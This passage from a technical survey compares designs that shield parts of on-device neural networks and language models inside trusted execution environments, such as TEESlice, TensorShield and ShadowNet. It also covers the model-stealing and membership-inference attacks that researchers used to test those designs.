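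In the DarkneTZ paper, Mo and colleagues reduced membership inference to guessing by shielding the output layer. Zhang and colleagues also shielded the last layer, but their membership inference attack was still right 81.10% of the time with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The results seem to contradict each other, probably because the attackers were different. According to Zhang and colleagues, the DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers tested against an attacker who didn't start from a public model. Their own attacker rebuilds the missing layer and reads confidence scores from the copy, so hiding the original scores doesn't help much.

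The study's tests of the five designs cover only image classifiers that are small by current standards, and most of the tasks involve ordinary photographs, which public models already handle well. A model fine-tuned on very different data, such as ultrasound scans, might differ more from its public starting point, leaving the attacker more to reconstruct. Serdab's poor result also does not measure how well it protects a homeowner's video.

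### Shielding more of the model

An owner could respond by moving more of the model into the enclave. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest share that would be enough. Let *A*(*C*) be the accuracy of the attack against a configuration *C*, and *A*(full) its accuracy against full shielding. The best configuration does the least computation in the enclave while satisfying

|*A*(*C*) − *A*(full)| < Δ

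where Δ is the extra risk the owner will accept. They repeated the attacks with more and more of each model shielded, and counted the additions and multiplications done in the enclave. This table shows the share of computation that had to stay there to prevent stealing when they shielded layers from the end of the network, as DarkneTZ does:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
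| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39.44% | 39.44% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.46% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.23% |

For AlexNet, shielding 39% of the computation was enough on two datasets, but the other two required shielding the whole network. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten classes of similar objects, so even a closely related task was a poor guide to how much to shield. Shielding the last layers required 82.13% on average. The other rules were no more predictable and required even more: 90.60% for the largest weights, 94.88% for the first layers and 95.42% for random layers. By the earlier estimate, a model with 82% of its computation in the enclave would take about 25 times as long as on the graphics processor alone, compared with 30 times for full shielding, which is little benefit for an owner who has also exposed some of the weights.

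These shares are approximate, because the researchers tested only a few settings. For the largest weights, for instance, they tested shielding 90% and 100% but nothing in between, so some models for which they report 100% might have needed slightly less.

Preventing membership inference took much less shielding. Protecting the last layers was enough, and this put an average of 16.51% of the computation in the enclave, and never more than 24%. The other rules averaged between 42% and 68%. This supports Mo and colleagues' view that the last layers reveal the most about the training examples, although protecting only one was usually not enough. This kind of partition might still be useful to an owner who worries only about the privacy of the training data.

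To find the right setting, an owner has to attack their own model at many settings, and repeat these tests after retraining the model or adapting it to another task. Zhang and colleagues consider this too much work to do for every combination of model and dataset. The tests also show only that the setting withstands the attacks the owner tried.

They attribute the failures to owners splitting the model after training it. An owner usually fine-tunes the whole public model on private data first, which changes the weights in every layer, so the offloaded part contains private information wherever the owner splits the model. Their alternative, TEESlice, decides what to offload before training and never trains that part on private data.

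This explains why no simple rule was reliable, but some layers may still be more valuable to an attacker than others. Training may hardly change one layer and completely change another. An owner who could measure these changes might be able to protect a finished model by shielding only the weights that matter.

### TensorShield: measuring which weights to shield

*TensorShield* takes this approach. It divides the model into tensors, here the blocks of weights that belong to single operations, and scores each one. In simplified notation, the score of a tensor with *n* weights is

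score = (1/*n*) Σ (∂*L*/∂*w*) Δ*w* × (1 − *s*)

The sum runs over the weights *w* in the tensor. *L* is the model's error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how quickly the error changes with a weight, and Δ*w* is the latest change training made to that weight. This part estimates how much the tensor's update affected the error. Dividing by *n* stops large tensors from ranking highly just because of their size.

The other factor compares the protected model with the public one. A technique called Grad-CAM maps which parts of a picture a tensor relies on, and *s* is the similarity between the two models' maps. If the maps are identical, *s* is 1 and the score is 0, because the attacker can get an equivalent tensor from the public model. If *s* is 0.2, the tensor keeps 80% of its importance.

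The owner then shields the highest-scoring tensors and simulates the attack by Zhang and colleagues. The usual target is a surrogate at most one percentage point more accurate than under full shielding. To save time, TensorShield doesn't train each surrogate fully. It compares the surrogate's initial error, and how quickly that error falls, with those of a surrogate trained against full shielding. This takes 10.9 rounds of training on average instead of 100. Once the shielded set meets the target, the system tests protecting a smaller part of each tensor.

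TensorShield protects the training data separately. It measures how much the model's intermediate results differ between training examples and new ones. The enclave masks those results before they leave only if the difference is large, whereas earlier designs masked all of them. Computation on each shielded tensor runs in the enclave or, in disguised form, on the graphics processor, whichever is faster on that device.

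The developers tested four image classifiers on four datasets. On average, surrogates were 1.03 times as accurate as under full shielding, and membership inference did no better than under full shielding. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, shielding about 8% of the weights was enough. The attack still succeeded when they instead shielded the last four layers, as DarkneTZ might, even though those layers contain more than 85% of the weights. The number of shielded weights is evidently a poor measure of protection.

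On a phone development board, TensorShield was on average 4.32 times as fast as Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the enclave. The advantage was greatest for large models. With the largest images, TensorShield was 16.89 times as fast for VGG16 but only 1.66 times as fast for MobileNetV2. It was also on average 5.85 times as fast as GroupCover, which disguises all the linear layers and offloads them, and at best 25.35 times as fast. The owner needs to measure how fast a device performs each operation only once for each type of device, which took 23 minutes on the phone board and 1 hour 25 minutes on a Raspberry Pi.

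The security results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the owner chooses which tensors to shield by running the same kind of attack that the developers used for the evaluation. Selection stops when that attack fails, so a result close to 1.00 is almost guaranteed. The test also keeps the 1% limit on queries. An attacker with ten times as many labels, or a better way of combining them with the exposed weights, might do much better. In the ResNet18 example, 92% of the weights are outside the enclave, and private data has influenced all of them.

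In their July 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues describe TensorShield's protection as close to that of a full TEE and repeat its speed figures. No outside group seems to have published an attack on the system. The lack of an independent test is a serious gap because DarkneTZ and Magnitude also did well in their developers' tests, then failed when others tried stronger attacks.

### Other ways to make the exposed part less useful

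Another option is to shield a part of the model that every calculation depends on. Huang and colleagues describe TSQP, a design for quantized models that keeps important scales in the enclave and offloads the 8-bit arithmetic to the graphics processor. Without the scales, an attacker has whole numbers proportional to the weights but doesn't know the weights' true size. An attacker who can compare those proportions with a public model could still estimate the scales. TSQP also makes the exposed parameters less similar to those of a public model, presumably to prevent this comparison.

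An owner can also reduce the value of the offloaded part during training. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the TBNet system trains two connected networks, one to run in the enclave and one to run outside it. It transfers knowledge to the enclave network while repeatedly pruning the exposed one, until the exposed network is of little use by itself. This addresses the problem Zhang and colleagues diagnosed more directly than finding a better way to divide a finished model, but it requires the owner to control the training.

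### SecureInfer: dividing a language model

The partitions described so far were designed mainly for image classifiers. Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) argue in *SecureInfer* that partitioning by depth works badly for language models, because what a language model has learned is spread over many layers. They instead divide each layer according to what its components do.

A language-model layer has an attention block, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. An owner may fine-tune the model by adding LoRA adapters, small matrices that hold the changes while the original weights stay fixed. SecureInfer treats the attention projections, feed-forward blocks and adapters as sensitive based on earlier research into attacks, rather than a score calculated for each model. It applies a random mask to data passing between the enclave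 and the graphics processor.

The paper is inconsistent about where the calculations happen. According to its abstract, the enclave runs the non-linear functions and the graphics processor does matrix multiplications on encrypted data. However, a table puts the non-linear functions on the graphics processor and the large multiplications of the attention and feed-forward blocks in the enclave. The table's split would leave little heavy work for the graphics processor, so the abstract's version seems to fit the measured speeds better.

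Nayan and colleagues tested a version of LLaMA-2 with four layers, whereas the smallest standard version has 32. The times are averages for each generated token:

| Where the model ran | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor only | 57 ms | 17.40 |
| SecureInfer | 118 ms | 8.44 |
| Main processor, no enclave | 448 ms | 2.23 |
| Enclave only | 554 ms | 1.81 |

SecureInfer took 2.06 times as long as the unprotected graphics processor but was 4.7 times as fast as the enclave alone. Running in the enclave took only about 24% longer than running on the main processor without it, so most of SecureInfer's speedup over the enclave came from using the graphics processor. The test computer had a powerful desktop graphics card and a 14th-generation Intel Core processor. Intel had already dropped SGX from its Core line, so the enclave may have run in simulation, without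 the memory encryption that slows a real one. A phone would have far less protected memory and a weaker accelerator.

To test security, Nayan and colleagues trained a smaller language model, TinyLlama, on the answers to 1,000 queries. Without a defence, 82.6% of TinyLlama's tokens matched the protected model's, compared with 56.4% with SecureInfer. A score measuring the overlap in the two models' wording fell from 0.45 to less than 0.12.

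The attacker's copy was probably worse because SecureInfer also randomly altered the model's outputs. Partitioning alone should not change the outputs, which were all the attacker saw, so it can hardly explain the improvement. An owner could alter outputs in the same way on a server, or in an enclave that holds the whole model.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the exposed parts of SecureInfer help an attacker. Testing that would require an attack like the one on DarkneTZ. The attacker would copy whatever is readable outside the enclave into a public LLaMA-2 and train the rest. Nayan and colleagues assume an attacker with only user-level access to the device. An owner who controls the operating system and can read the graphics processor's memory would be a stronger attacker, and, as with TensorShield, no outside group appears to have tested the design against one.

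## Keeping everything trained on private data inside the enclave

The earlier partitions exposed weights that private data had changed. Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice to avoid this by dividing the model before training it on private data. A public pretrained model runs on the graphics processor with its weights unchanged. The owner's data trains only small additional layers, called slices, which stay in the enclave. An attacker who reads the weights on the graphics processor therefore gets only the public model.

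An earlier design, eNNclave, also kept public layers outside the enclave, but trained only a private last layer. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, accuracy fell by an average of 34%. A single last layer can use only the features the public model extracts. TEESlice attaches private slices throughout the network, so they can change the data as it passes through.

### Training the slices

A slice takes the output of one layer of the public model, known as the backbone, and contributes to the input of a later layer. Zhang and colleagues adapted this arrangement from NetTailor, a training method that had nothing to do with security and produced too many slices for an enclave. They added pruning to reduce the number:

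1. The owner connects slices between backbone layers that are less than three positions apart. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds.
2. Each slice has an importance *α*, a number that multiplies its output. The owner trains the slices and the *α* values together on private data, with a penalty for complexity as well as for errors.
3. The owner removes every slice whose *α* is below a threshold, set at 0.05.
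4. If the model is still more than 99% as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned model, the owner removes the few slices with the smallest *α* and trains the rest again. If it isn't, the owner continues training without removing any.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the owner keeps the last version that met the accuracy target.

If the ordinary model is 80% accurate, for example, the target is 79.2%. Pruning affects speed and accuracy but not secrecy, because every remaining slice runs in the enclave, so the owner doesn't have to attack the model at many settings to find a safe one, as they did with the earlier partitions. But they need to know how accurate an ordinary fine-tuned model would be, which may mean training one as well.

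### One inference

On the device, the graphics processor computes the backbone's linear layers, and the enclave computes the slices and the backbone's non-linear functions. Although the backbone's weights are public, the numbers passing through it depend on the slices. An attacker who could see what entered and left a slice could train a replacement for it, so the enclave encrypts everything it sends out.

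For a linear layer *g* with input *h*, the steps are:

1. The enclave rounds *h* to 8-bit whole numbers.
2. It adds a random mask *r* and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. The graphics processor receives (*h* + *r*) mod *p*.
3. The graphics processor applies *g* and returns the result.
4. The enclave subtracts *g*(*r*), which leaves *g*(*h*) because *g* is linear.
5. The enclave applies the non-linear function, adds the output of any slice that joins at this point, and moves on to the next layer.

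Suppose *p* is 101, the layer multiplies its input by 3, the input is 5 and the mask is 99. The graphics processor receives 5 + 99 = 104, which is 3 mod 101, and returns 9. Multiplying the mask by 3 gives 297, which is 95 mod 101. Subtracting 95 from 9 gives −86, which is 15 mod 101, the correct product of 3 and 5. The prime has to be larger than any possible result, or the answer will wrap around.

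If the enclave uses each mask only once, the attacker learns nothing from the number 3, since any input could have produced it with some mask. But computing *g*(*r*) takes as much work as the layer itself. Zhang and colleagues propose that the provider or the enclave do this in advance, and their breakdown of inference time doesn't include it. A device that answered queries continuously could run out of prepared masks and have to wait for more. Reusing masks is dangerous. Saini, Jiang and Liu showed this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) by breaking other designs that build their masks from a small fixed set.

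The device's owner might also return false results from the graphics processor. To detect this, the enclave chooses a random list of numbers *s* and computes *Ws* in advance, where *W* is the layer's weight matrix. It then checks whether (*hW*)*s* equals *h*(*Ws*). This takes far less work than computing *hW* again, and a wrong result almost never passes.

### Protection, accuracy and speed

Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice with their earlier attacks, assuming that the attacker knows the backbone and the structure of the slices. Across the 12 combinations of network and dataset, surrogates were on average 1.23 times as accurate as under full shielding, compared with 3.76 times for SOTER, the best of the earlier partitions. Membership inference was right exactly 50% of the time in every case, no better than guessing.

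These are the results for ResNet18, the network that also served as the backbone in all the main tests:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate accuracy, full shielding | 19.88% | 15.41% | 21.66% | 45.41% |
| Surrogate accuracy, TEESlice | 31.40% | 10.90% | 29.19% | 51.95% |
| Accuracy of the ordinary model | 95.47% | 79.94% | 87.51% | 86.97% |
| Accuracy of the TEESlice model | 93.65% | 76.79% | 86.22% | 88.24% |
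| Share of computation in the enclave | 3.80% | 5.33% | 3.80% | 4.58% |
| Images per second | 63.81 | 46.63 | 65.24 | 58.03 |

The surrogates did slightly better against TEESlice than against full shielding in eight of the 12 combinations, and slightly worse in the other four. This doesn't necessarily mean that TEESlice leaks, because the result also depends on the structure the attacker chooses for the surrogate. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a surrogate with the structure of the ordinary model reached only 17.33%, while one that included the slices reached 31.40%. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 on CIFAR-100, they found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

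They found no significant loss of accuracy either. Excluding AlexNet, which improved because ResNet18 is a more capable network, the average loss was 0.34%. But the statistical test compared only eight pairs of models and could easily have missed a small loss. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet18 model lost more than three percentage points, well beyond the 1% the pruning procedure is meant to allow.

With TEESlice, the enclave did an average of 4.95% of the computation. The earlier partitions needed 82% to 95% in the enclave to prevent stealing as well as full shielding does, hence the claim that TEESlice has over 10 times less overhead. An owner concerned only about membership inference would gain less, because shielding the last layers of an ordinary model achieved the same protection with 16.51% of the computation in the enclave.

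On a desktop computer with SGX and a graphics card, TEESlice was on average 18.37 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Part of this speedup comes from replacing the model rather than partitioning it. To protect a VGG16, TEESlice uses a ResNet18 with slices instead, and a ResNet18 is about five times as fast as a VGG16 even when both run entirely in the enclave. For ResNet18 itself, TEESlice was 6.1 to 8.5 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Running without protection on the graphics card was still 4.4 to 6.2 times faster than TEESlice. Computing the slices took 40% of TEESlice's time, moving data between the enclave and the graphics card took 36%, the non-linear functions took 21%, and computation on the graphics card took less than 3%.

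In *TEESlice*, an extended version of the work, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also ran the backbone on the main processor outside the enclave. Averaged over five networks, this was 18.1 times as fast as full shielding, compared with 23.3 times on the graphics processor, so a device without a powerful accelerator could still benefit. Memory would be a bigger problem on a phone, because the protected part needed between 32 and 64 MB. That fits in an older SGX enclave but not in the 10 to 32 MB that Moon and colleagues describe as typical of TrustZone.

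### Extending TEESlice to transformers

The extended version adapts TEESlice to language models, which are transformers, by using LoRA adapters as the slices. Each adapter is a pair of narrow matrices placed alongside a large one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter of width 4 has 32,768 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer. Training an *α* for each adapter proved too difficult, so Li and colleagues estimate an adapter's importance by adding up the absolute values of its weights. They then remove the least important adapters and retrain, as before.

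Attention makes encryption harder. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so the enclave can calculate the mask's effect before the input arrives. Attention multiplies two quantities, a query *q* and a key *k*, that both depend on the input. With a mask on each, the graphics processor would compute

(*q* + *a*)(*k* + *b*) = *qk* + *qb* + *ak* + *ab*

where *a* and *b* are the masks. The enclave wants *qk* but can prepare only *ab*. Calculating *qb* and *ak* would take at least as much work as calculating *qk* directly.

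Li and colleagues avoid this by replacing some of the attention blocks with linear attention, a simpler kind that multiplies its input by fixed weights. Linear attention is less accurate, so during training each block blends the two kinds in a proportion that the model learns. Training rewards the use of linear attention, and afterwards the owner replaces only the blocks that rely little on the original kind. The new blocks have their own weights, and training those on private data before offloading them would put private information outside the enclave again.

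The evidence for large language models is thin. Li and colleagues present their main test under the heading of large language models, but it used vision transformers, which classify images. The adapters that remained after pruning accounted for about 0.09% of the computation, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The 0.09% excludes the non-linear functions and any original attention that stays in the enclave. The test did not measure resistance to stealing.

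A separate test attacked BART, a small language model, on three text classification tasks. The attacker's surrogate models averaged 55.49% accuracy against TEESlice, 56.05% against full shielding and 81.46% without protection. This supports the approach for text classifiers, but a model that writes long answers gives an attacker much more to learn from.

### MirrorNet and TBNet

TEESlice spends over a third of its time moving data in and out of the enclave. Two related designs reduce this traffic by sending intermediate results in only one direction. Each runs an exposed network in the normal world and passes its intermediate results to a second network in the enclave. Only the final label leaves the enclave, so there are no secret intermediate values to encrypt.

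In *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the exposed network has the same architecture as the owner's original model. The enclave network has the same kinds of layers but far fewer channels (the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces), typically one to four per layer. The owner trains both networks together so that the pair is accurate but the exposed network is much less accurate by itself. On a Raspberry Pi, an attacker who copied the exposed network got a model up to 18.6 percentage points less accurate than the protected one, and the protection added as little as 0.99% overhead.

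MirrorNet breaks TEESlice's rule by also training the exposed network on private data. Liu and colleagues recommend starting the exposed network from random weights, even if a public model is available, so that the pair depends more on the enclave network. Everything the exposed network learns about the task then comes from the owner's data. They also showed how useful what a network has learned can be to an attacker by removing the last layer of a small image classifier and restoring its full accuracy within 20 rounds of training on 1% of the data.

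TBNet, from several of the same researchers, tries to correct another weakness. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *TBNet*, criticise MirrorNet for exposing the original architecture, which can be valuable in itself if the owner designed it. TBNet works as follows:

1. The owner's finished model becomes the exposed network, and the enclave gets a new network with the same architecture.
2. The owner trains the two together, which transfers part of the first network's knowledge to the second.
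3. The owner removes the 10% of channels that matter least to the pair, then retrains both. This repeats until accuracy falls too far.
4. The exposed network goes back to its state before the most recent pruning round, so its architecture no longer matches the one in the enclave.

The exposed network is only one pruning round behind, so the difference in architecture is small and an attacker would still learn roughly what the enclave contains. Hiding the architecture also matters little to an owner who started from a well-known public one, and TEESlice assumes that the attacker knows the architecture.

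Liu and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with the exposed network as it stood:

| Network and dataset | Original model | TBNet | Exposed network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG18, CIFAR-10 | 91.29% | 90.72% | 69.80% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.27% | 91.68% | 10.00% |
| VGG18, CIFAR-100 | 67.41% | 68.37% | 42.64% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 71.03% | 69.49% | 20.29% |

ResNet20 was the best protected because the exposed version lacks the shortcuts between layers that such a network relies on. For VGG18, the attacker got a fairly good model without further training. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker fine-tune the exposed VGG18 on all of the CIFAR-100 training data, it reached 65.59% accuracy, slightly below TBNet's 68.37%. They present this as evidence of robust protection, but an attacker with all the training data has little reason to steal the model.

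TBNet also saves less than TEESlice. Compared with running the whole model in the enclave, it cut protected memory use by a factor of up to 2.45 but was at most 1.22 times as fast, because the enclave still runs a substantial network. On the Raspberry Pi, one VGG18 inference took 1.96 seconds instead of 2.40. A faster accelerator would speed up only the exposed network.

### Shielding only some of the adapters

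For language models, the simplest way to follow TEESlice's rule is to keep every fine-tuned adapter in the enclave and run the public model outside it. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for servers. Companies with specialist knowledge train adapters on their own data, prune them, and load them into enclaves that the server's operator can't read. A company can later withdraw its knowledge by destroying its enclave. With GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, the system matched the accuracy of ordinary LoRA and was 8.1 to 11.9 times as fast as running everything in an enclave on the main processor.

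In this approach, communication adds more overhead than the adapters' calculations. If every layer has an adapter, each token's data has to enter and leave the enclave many times. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic by shielding only the adapters that would help an attacker most. It adds random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing. It then prunes the sensitive adapters and keeps them in the enclave, and sends the others to the graphics processor.

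Surrogate models trained against AegisGuard were about 39% accurate, the same as under full shielding. AegisGuard had a third to half the latency of the best earlier partitions and used a quarter as much enclave memory.

However, this selection brings back the risk that TEESlice was meant to remove. The offloaded adapters were trained on private data, so their safety again depends on how well the owner measured sensitivity. An exposed adapter may be easier to study than an exposed layer of an ordinary fine-tuned model, because the adapter contains only what private training changed, while the attacker would have to compare the layer with its public version to find that change. TEESlice also ranks its slices by importance, but it deletes the unimportant ones instead of exposing them.

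AegisGuard exposes much less than DarkneTZ because most of the weights it offloads are public, and it defends well against model stealing. But, as with TensorShield, the owner chooses what to protect by its effect on stealing, and the main evidence for that choice is success against the same kind of attack. A different attack might make better use of the exposed adapters, and a ranking based on stealing does not show which adapters reveal the most about individual training examples. An owner who needs to protect the training data has good reason to accept the extra delay and keep all the adapters inside the enclave.

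### Dependence on a public model

No outside group seems to have published an attack that recovers TEESlice's slices. However, a later attack on LoRA models shows how much the choice of public backbone can help an attacker who only sends queries. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer with LoRA on five image datasets and then tried to copy each model. Their attack uses a language model and an image generator to make pictures from the class names, then trains a new adapter on the protected model's answers. One version saves queries by concentrating on pictures that are difficult for its current copy.

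With 10,000 queries and the same public model as the owner, the attackers' best copies were 85.5% to 96.6% as accurate as the originals, depending on the dataset. With a different public model, the range was 49% to 76%. These copies were trained on the protected model's confidence scores. When the model returned only labels, the accuracy of one attack's copy at recognising bird species fell from 75.35% to 67.00%, so hiding the scores helped only moderately.

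The attack used far more queries than Zhang and colleagues allowed in their main tests. Their limit was 1% of the training set, or about 54 queries for the dataset behind the 96.6% figure, which has about 5,400 training pictures. An enclave that enforced such a limit would make this attack much harder. Wang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the owner trains two accurate adapters that disagree as much as possible, and picks one at random for each query. On bird pictures, this defence reduced the accuracy of the more efficient version of their attack by 9.63% when the attacker had the owner's public model, and by 14.34% when the attacker had a different one.

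StolenLoRA would work just as well against a model that runs entirely in an enclave if the attacker could guess which public model it was built on. With TEESlice, the attacker doesn't have to guess, because they can read the backbone on the graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues already assume the attacker knows the backbone in their full-shielding baseline, so their comparison doesn't measure what an owner might gain by keeping the choice of backbone secret.

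The owner also needs a public model that suits the task. For unusual data, such as readings from an industrial sensor, the slices might have to do much more of the computation, and running them in the enclave would slow the model. An owner who has already fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way can't divide it into public and private parts, and has to go back to the public model and train new slices or adapters on the original data.

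TEESlice can't protect a model that a company pretrained itself and never released, because every weight is private and none can be left unprotected outside the enclave. This includes the expensive proprietary language models that TZ-LLM is meant to protect. Their owners have to run the whole model in protected memory or disguise the weights before offloading them.

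## Reordering and rescaling the weights outside the enclave

An owner whose weights are all private can still use an untrusted graphics processor by changing the weights before releasing them, which researchers call weight obfuscation. Either the enclave or the owner's server, working in advance, turns the weight matrix *W* into a different matrix *W̃* and releases only *W̃*. For an input *X*, the graphics processor computes *XW̃*, and the enclave converts the result to *XW*.

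The conversion has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or the enclave might as well do the multiplication itself. This rules out the most obvious disguise, adding an independent random number to every weight. The random numbers would hide *W* well, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* points out that removing their effect takes as much work as computing *XW*.

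### Permutation and scaling

Column permutation puts the columns of *W* in a secret order:

*W̃* = *W*Π,  *XW* = (*XW̃*)Π⁻¹

Π is a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying by it only reorders the columns. The enclave undoes this by copying the outputs back to their original positions, which takes no arithmetic.

Column scaling multiplies each column by its own secret number:

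*W̃* = *WD*,  *XW* = (*XW̃*)*D*⁻¹

*D* has the secret numbers *d*₁ to *dₙ* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The enclave divides the first output by *d*₁, the second by *d*₂, and so on. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 4,096 divisions per input vector, while the layer itself takes about 16.8 million multiplications.

Suppose the columns of *W* are (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the input is (1, 2). The true output is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4, 1 × 1 + 2 × 0), or (11, 1). The enclave multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, which gives (6, 8) and (3, 0), and then swaps the two columns. The graphics processor returns (3, 22). The enclave swaps these numbers back to get (22, 3) and divides them by 2 and 3 to get (11, 1).

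An attacker can't find the right order by trying them all, since 768 columns have more than 10^1,800 possible orders. But reordering and rescaling don't change the direction of a column. For example, doubling (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which is twice as long but points the same way. An attacker who knew roughly where the original columns pointed could recognise them at any length and in any order. Repeating the operations adds no protection, because any series of permutations and scalings is equivalent to one scaling followed by one permutation.

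### Four designs

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *ShadowNet*, protect image classifiers on phones with TrustZone. In a convolutional layer, a filter (the set of weights that produces one output channel) plays the role of a column. For each filter *w*, ShadowNet releases

*ŵ* = *λw* + *f*

where *λ* is a secret random number and *f* is a random filter that serves as a mask. The enclave subtracts the mask's contribution from the result and divides by *λ*. Calculating that contribution in the enclave would be slow, so the graphics processor does it too, using the mask filters as extra filters in the same layer. Several real filters share each mask, which limits the extra work. In the paper's example, a layer with 64 filters grows to 76.

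In ShadowNet, TrustZone holds the non-linear functions, the normalisation layers and the secrets needed to restore the results. The test board had only 14 MB of secure memory for trusted applications, while AlexNet's weights take up 242 MB. ShadowNet increased inference time by 61% for AlexNet and 221% for ResNet-44. It added 48 to 284 milliseconds across the four networks that Sun and colleagues tested.

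SOTER, which keeps a random selection of layers in the enclave, disguises the rest more simply. It multiplies all the weights in an offloaded layer by one secret number, which it changes from time to time, and the enclave divides the layer's output by that number. This takes almost no time compared with running the other layers inside the enclave. If the 20% of layers that SOTER usually keeps there account for 20% of the computation, then by the earlier estimate the model would take nearly seven times as long as on the graphics processor alone.

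In *TransLinkGuard* (2024), the owner reorders the weights of each transformer layer using a different secret permutation. A layer produces useful results only if its input is in the matching order, so the released weights produce nonsense without the enclave. The enclave puts the data into that order during an "authorization" step in the preceding layer. It also encrypts the data with a one-time mask before the graphics processor handles it, so an attacker can't simply compare the data before and after reordering.

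TSQP also relies on scaling. The enclave multiplies the graphics processor's whole-number results by the secret scales. During training, the owner adds a penalty for exposed parameters that resemble a public model's. This takes extra time, and too strong a penalty makes the model less accurate.

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) timed two of these designs on a desktop computer with SGX and a graphics card. They compared them with Slalom, which divides the work in the same way but leaves the weights readable. ViT-Base is an image classifier, and the other two models are language models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, the larger with 1.5 billion weights.

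| Time per input (ms) | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom, weights readable | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| ShadowNet | 305 | 670 | 6,042 |
| Whole model in the enclave | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |

TSQP's disguise added 1% to 2% to the baseline, compared with 34% to 39% for ShadowNet's. TSQP was 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave, and its advantage was greatest for the largest model. These figures don't include TSQP's additional training time.

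### Removing ShadowNet's masks

Zhang and colleagues published the first of the three main attacks on these disguises in 2023, as part of their benchmark of partition designs. Their attack exploits the masks that ShadowNet's filters share. If two released filters contain the same mask, subtracting one from the other cancels it. The masks' variance was about 100 times that of real weights, so the attacker can tell when a subtraction has removed a mask. The result is either a real filter or the difference between two real filters.

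This gives the attacker the filters but not their order. To recover the order, the attacker compares each filter with those in the same layer of the public model and assigns it the position of the closest match. The attack requires no queries up to this point. The attacker then trains the reassembled model as in the attacks on the other partitions.

According to the paper's main text, the attack recovered 95% of the obfuscated weights. The appendix gives a narrower result, that the attack found the correct positions of more than 95% of the filters.

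The version of ShadowNet in that appendix has masks and a secret order but lacks the random factor *λ*, which would make the attack harder. A real filter multiplied by a large number would no longer be small compared with the masks, and its distance from the public filter would be a poor indication of whether the two matched. The 95% figure therefore shows that sharing masks and shuffling filters isn't enough, but not how well the attack would work against ShadowNet's full design.

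### Matching columns by direction

Comparing directions instead of distances solves the scaling problem. The developers of GroupCover, a 2024 design, used this idea to attack earlier obfuscation schemes before proposing their own. According to *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026), the attack works because a model's weights have very similar directions before and after fine-tuning, which lets an attacker undo simple transformations such as SOTER's. *Amulet* describes the method as a similarity search that works backwards to group the filters of a convolutional network.

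The GroupCover paper also describes a way to detect disguises that change only a few weights. When a trained layer's weights were sorted by size, the values formed a smooth curve. Replacing some of the important weights left visible clusters in the curve, so an attacker could see which weights to retrain. One such scheme, NNSplitter, changes only 0.002% of the weights, so an attacker who finds them already has nearly the whole model.

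Wang and colleagues extended the directional attack to transformers in 2025 and called their version ArrowMatch. They first measured how far fine-tuning turns a column, using cosine distance, which is 0 for columns that point the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned column was only 0.0006 from its original public column. The next closest public column was 0.80 away, and a random one 0.995. Fine-tuning makes small changes to a model that already works, so the columns rarely need to turn far.

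The earlier example shows how the attack uses this. Suppose the owner fine-tuned (3, 4) and (1, 0) from the public columns (3.1, 3.9) and (1, 0.1). The attacker sees (3, 0) and (6, 8) on the graphics processor and compares both with the public columns:

| Released column | Distance from (3.1, 3.9) | Distance from (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| (6, 8) | 0.0004 | 0.32 |

The closest matches reveal the order of the columns. The attacker then shrinks each released column to the length of its public counterpart, which turns (6, 8) into about (2.99, 3.99) and (3, 0) into about (1.00, 0). The resulting columns are already close to the private ones, and closer than the public columns are. Finally, the attacker trains the model with these columns on a few labelled examples to correct the lengths.

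The attacker needs to read the memory outside the enclave and identify the public model, but doesn't have to break into the enclave or interfere with the calculation. Wang and colleagues limited the labelled examples to less than 1% of the size of the owner's training set.

The attack targeted ShadowNet, SOTER, TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo, a cloud training scheme that also scales and reorders weights. The researchers did not test KV-Shield and CoreGuard because these use the same kind of permutation as TransLinkGuard. The attack recovered the correct position of at least 99.98% of the columns in the three smaller models, and the recovered lengths were at least 98% accurate.

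The next table shows the surrogates' accuracy for five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Food101 contains pictures of 101 kinds of food. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 it is to decide whether a film review is positive. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018.

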